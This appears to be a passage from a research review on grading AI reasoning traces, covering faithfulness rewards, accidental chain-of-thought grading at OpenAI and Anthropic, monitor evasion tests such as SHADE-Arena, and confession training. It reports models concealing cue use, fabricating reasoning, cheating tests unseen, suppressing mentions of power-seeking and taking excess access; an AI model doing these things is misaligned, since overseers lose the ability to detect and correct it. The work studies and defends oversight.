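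The reasoning behind correct answers to the news questions also improved, with the share of unsupported sentences falling from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for the Qwen model. Nie and colleagues counted these sentences with Qwen3-32B, a different model from the training grader, which makes it less likely that the trained models had only learned to satisfy that grader. With an outcome reward alone, the DeepSeek model's reasoning became less faithful to the passage during training, even as its answers became more faithful.

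The models could exploit the sentence rewards by writing sentences that agree with the passage but add nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore subtract 0.2 when a sentence closely repeats an earlier one, and the deduction grows by another 0.2 each time the model returns to the same point. Without this penalty, the DeepSeek model scored between one and two points lower on each measure.

### Checking the reasoning against the answer

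Exam questions in law and medicine often come without a passage to check the reasoning against. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead check whether the reasoning contradicts the answer. When they trained a model with an outcome reward on multiple-choice questions from a judicial exam, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen answer rose from 7% to 31%.

The grader is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with no special training. It reads the reasoning and lists the options that the reasoning endorses. If the list differs from the final answer, or if the reasoning never makes its judgments clear, the response loses reward. This task requires no legal knowledge, only the ability to recognise statements such as "option B is invalid".

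| Exam | Training | Right answers | Reasoning matches answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | None | 29.3% | 92.3% | 28.5% |
| Law | Outcome reward | 58.5% | 69.3% | 45.0% |
| Law | Full method | 56.4% | 94.1% | 54.4% |
| Medicine | None | 49.4% | 88.7% | 42.5% |
| Medicine | Outcome reward | 63.6% | 81.3% | 57.8% |
| Medicine | Full method | 66.2% | 89.5% | 63.3% |

The full method also recombines the options of easy questions into harder ones. Without that step, the last column would be 52.3% for law and 59.7% for medicine, so the consistency check accounts for most of the gain in law but only about a third of it in medicine. People who had passed the relevant professional exams rated samples of the responses for correctness, and the average rating rose only from 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

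Reasoning that matches the answer can still be wrong. After training with the full method, 91% of the wrong answers in law matched their reasoning, compared with 58% after training with the outcome reward. The higher match rate still helps readers, because they can see which mistake led to the answer.

The grader worked only after a preparatory stage. For the first 15 updates, Lin and colleagues rewarded the model only for discussing the options one at a time, ignoring both the grader and the answer. When they skipped this stage, the responses became much shorter and shallower, and the model increasingly discussed the options as a group, even on questions that called for detailed analysis. Lin and colleagues think the model learned that simple reasoning attracts fewer penalties, and that it may also have hidden more complex reasoning to avoid them.

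Training with a weaker grader again produced simpler and more superficial reasoning. Judged against DeepSeek-V3's verdicts, this 1.5-billion-parameter grader caught 40% of inconsistent responses, while the 7-billion-parameter one caught 94%. When Lin and colleagues told the larger grader to reward only responses free of any error, the share of law responses that were both right and consistent was 42.0%, lower than with the outcome reward alone. In medicine the same instruction helped slightly. A small grader seems to do better with a narrow question that it can answer.

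### When a grader rewards concealment

A trace can agree with both the passage and the answer and still misdescribe how the model reached that answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, show how a reward model can encourage this. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use those solutions. In a second task, they asked the model to fill in "his" or "her" in a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, and told it not to rely on stereotypes.

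They scored sample responses to the algebra problems with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Without the instruction, right answers scored highly whether or not the model admitted in its explanation that it had used the book. With the instruction, the reward model penalised right answers that came with an admission but still gave high scores to right answers without one. A model that has used the book therefore gets a higher reward if it doesn't say so.

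Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised the share of stereotyped pronouns from 56.9% to 73.1%, while the share of explanations that acknowledged a stereotype rose only from 22.9% to 32.6%. On algebra problems, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 93.3%, while the share of explanations that admitted using the solution in the prompt fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. The algebra result is weaker evidence of concealment because the advantage of having the solution in the prompt shrank slightly, from 17.0 to 15.1 percentage points. Much of the accuracy gain must therefore have come from the reward model picking correct answers whether or not the prompt contained the solution.

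Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model on preference pairs, each made of the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest among ten. To give the reward model evidence of whether the cue had affected the answer, they also ran each prompt without the cue, replacing the solution with an unrelated one or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". If the answer changed, they added a sentence admitting use of the cue to the original response and scored the result with the reward model. A stricter version added the admission only if the cue had led the model to the right or stereotyped answer.

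The table gives the share of explanations that left out an influence, meaning that the model gave the right or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present and the explanation did not disclose that the cue was used. The figures are based on the majority of 16 samples.

| Training | Algebra | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Reward model reads the response | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| Admission added whenever the answer changed | 34.6% | 11.1% |
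| Admission added only when the cue led to the favoured answer | 34.3% | 15.2% |

The reward model's input included every explanation, but training on its preferences still made concealment more common. The added evidence removed most or all of the increase on the pronoun task and less than half of it on the algebra task. It reduced concealment in 14 of 16 comparisons across the two tasks, two reward models and two sampling methods. Both exceptions were on the algebra task.

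The method also depends on knowing which cue to test. A developer can remove a solution from a prompt and see whether the answer changes, but can't do the same for every consideration that might have influenced an answer.

### Why OpenAI leaves reasoning ungraded

OpenAI leaves reasoning traces ungraded so that they stay informative. The forum post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* quotes an early statement of the policy, in which OpenAI expected that it might one day monitor traces for signs that a model was manipulating a user. For that to work, it wrote, "the model must have freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", so it could not train the traces to comply with its policies or please users. In December 2024, the company added that it avoided putting direct optimization pressure on the reasoning so that traces would be less likely to be deceptive.

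Monitoring has since become more central to OpenAI's plans. The company reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

The selection rule shows why a monitor is risky as a grader. Suppose honest attempts at a programming task pass the tests half the time, and cheating always passes. If the grader rewards only passing the tests, cheating spreads whether or not the trace mentions it. If a monitor also reads the traces and gives a 0 to every attempt that mentions cheating, those attempts score worse than honest ones, and that kind of cheating disappears. Cheating that the trace doesn't mention still scores 1, so it spreads, and the monitor catches no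 cheating. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) proposed using a language model to catch cheating in this way. According to Ferreira and colleagues, it also found that optimizing a model against such a monitor may lead the model to fabricate its reasoning.

This argument is strongest for misconduct, where the trace is the main evidence and a model can gain reward by hiding what it did. It is weaker against Nie and colleagues' grader, which can compare each sentence with a passage. But a model that has learned to write traces for a reader on one kind of task may do so on others, including those where a safety team hopes to find candid reasoning. OpenAI's policy avoids that risk but gives up the improvements that grading the reasoning can bring.

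### The accidental grading of GPT-5.4

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own policy. Its system for automatically detecting when a grader receives reasoning traces had found several cases in past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the graders that received reasoning traces had scored 1.5% of the training samples.

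Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed a draft that OpenAI shared with it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review describes two main tests. In the first, OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that could not (an input ablation). They agreed about as closely as two graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. The second test tracked a monitorability score, which measures how much another model can infer from the reasoning traces. This score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the accident had not affected the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

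Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the accident had probably done little damage. It estimated that the tests removed about 80% of the extra concern it would have had about deploying these models without them. Given the results, a large effect on the graders is unlikely, but the tests could have missed a small or rare one. If two graders that never see the reasoning disagree on, say, 3% of samples because their prompts differ, the comparison can't detect a further 1% caused by the reasoning.

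The review describes a hypothetical case that might have gone unnoticed, in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected samples and the grader penalized only those samples. That would be 15 in every million samples. (The review says 150, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could then have learned to stop mentioning such goals, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI told the reviewers that this scenario was unlikely but could not share its reasons.

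The average score over all samples is a poor measure of the pressure on something so rare. If the grader lowers the score from 1 to 0 whenever the goal appears, the average changes by only 0.001, but the difference between samples with and without the goal is a full point. Under the idealised selection rule, the odds of mentioning the goal would fall five times as fast as the odds of a citation rose in the earlier example, where the difference was 0.2. If the model is trained by ordinary gradient ascent instead, the odds of something this rare change about a thousand times more slowly than under that rule. The ablation can't show which description is more accurate.

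It is also unclear how much training counts as a little. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning changed 1% of the scores in the affected 1.5% of the run, that would be 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this could be more than almost any published experiment on the subject has used. The KL penalty's effect on Olmo's reasoning suggests that weak pressure can matter when nothing opposes it.

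OpenAI addressed this with further experiments in which it deliberately put pressure on reasoning, for example to sound more confident. In all but one, the pressure affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and it did not substantially change the reasoning. Redwood Research found this compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested, but noted that other properties, such as rare mentions of bad intentions, might change more easily. It estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to suppress this kind of evidence.

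Even in that case, the traces would probably reveal when a model tried to do something harmful, according to the review. But they would no longer provide earlier evidence that the model had bad goals. Later models that learn from its outputs could also inherit the problem.

### The exposure of Claude's reasoning

A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a larger exposure in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had exposed the reasoning to the code that computes rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, the graders that received the reasoning included a preference model. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

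Anthropic does not know how much this changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the accident affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for this one. The accident might have contributed, but so might the model's greater general ability. In another test, replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not lower its performance, so at least on those problems the exact wording did not carry hidden useful information.

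Training could also shape the traces in ways other than the accident. Anthropic had used tools that could read the reasoning to filter some of the transcripts for supervised fine-tuning. Those transcripts came from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, including some that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview also sometimes reasons in the text it shows to users, where graders can score that reasoning.

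Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that this last route probably matters more than the accidents. It tentatively suggests that Claude models write down noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Claude models don't separate thinking from output very strictly. If so, hiding the reasoning field from graders is not enough to keep optimization pressure off the reasoning.

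The article lists two earlier incidents. In one, a separate error exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, reasoning from Claude Opus 4 reached graders, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent it. The article also praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of optimization pressure. OpenAI's disclosure came soon afterwards, which suggests that outsiders can tell little about what a grader reads.

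The problem continued in two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to a news story carried by Webull, Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for these models. The company aims to bring the figure below 0.1% with new controls.

### Checking what reaches the grader

Neither company meant to grade the reasoning in these runs, so a stated policy is weak evidence about what a grader received. The most direct check is to read the grader's exact input. Redwood Research argues that looking at 100 random samples would probably have revealed the error behind the 8%, provided the reviewer knew what to look for. The table gives the chance that at least one of 100 random samples contains exposed reasoning.

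| Share of samples exposed | Example | Chance of finding one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Claude Mythos Preview | over 99.9% |
| 2.7% | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lower bound | 94% |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% |
| 0.1% | Anthropic's target | 10% |
| 0.01% | Earlier error in Claude Opus 4.6, upper bound | 1% |

To have a 95% chance of finding an exposure that affects 0.1% of samples, a developer would have to read about 3,000 samples. Since these errors tend to affect particular kinds of tasks, checking a few samples from every training environment makes more sense than drawing them all at random. The developer could also look more closely at the end of training, which may have more influence on the final model.

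Redwood Research also proposes an automated test that ablates the reasoning and flags any score that changes by more than its usual variation. This would catch cases that are easy to miss when reading the code, such as a grader that receives the reasoning as part of a longer transcript.

The result depends on what the altered reasoning contains. Swapping one ordinary trace for another might not change the score, even if an admission of cheating would change it a lot. To test for the pressure that Redwood Research worries about in GPT-5.4 Thinking, a developer would have to insert such admissions. A grader that passes this test might still be affected by something nobody thought to insert, so removing the reasoning from the grader's input is safer than relying on the grader to ignore it.

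### Grading a confession separately

A developer who wants honest reports but doesn't want to grade the reasoning can ask for the report separately. OpenAI researchers tried this in December 2025 with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answered, they asked it for a confession, an account of whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. A judge scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the answer. When the model had broken a rule or misled the user in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

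Separating the rewards matters because disclosing cheating then doesn't reduce the model's reward. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, a single score covered the answer and the explanation, so disclosing the use of the book lowered the reward for a right answer. With separate scores, a model that cheats and discloses it keeps its reward for the answer and gets another for the disclosure.

The judge doesn't have to catch every lie for this to work. Suppose that a confession scores 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, and that the judge rejects a false denial with probability *d* and a true admission with probability *f*. After the model has cheated, denying it scores 1 − *d* on average and admitting it scores 1 − *f*, so training favours the admission whenever *d* is larger than *f*. If the judge rejects 30% of denials and 5% of admissions, denying scores 0.70 on average and admitting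 scores 0.95. If the judge accepts both equally often, the pressure towards honesty disappears, and if it accepts smooth denials more often than awkward admissions, training favours lying.

A confession comes after the answer, so the answer's reward puts no direct pressure on it. The method also leaves the reasoning trace ungraded, which lets a safety team compare the trace with the confession. Habits could still carry over from one to the other because the same weights produce both. A model can only confess to what it has noticed, so confessions will miss honest mistakes and perhaps some influences, such as the stereotypes in Ferreira and colleagues' second task.

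Anthropic has used a related approach to discourage Claude Mythos Preview from reckless actions, such as giving itself more access than it should have. Some of its training tasks begin after the model appears to have already taken such an action, and they train it to admit what went wrong and avoid making things worse. These tasks don't reward finishing the original job, because doing so could teach the model to misbehave more discreetly.
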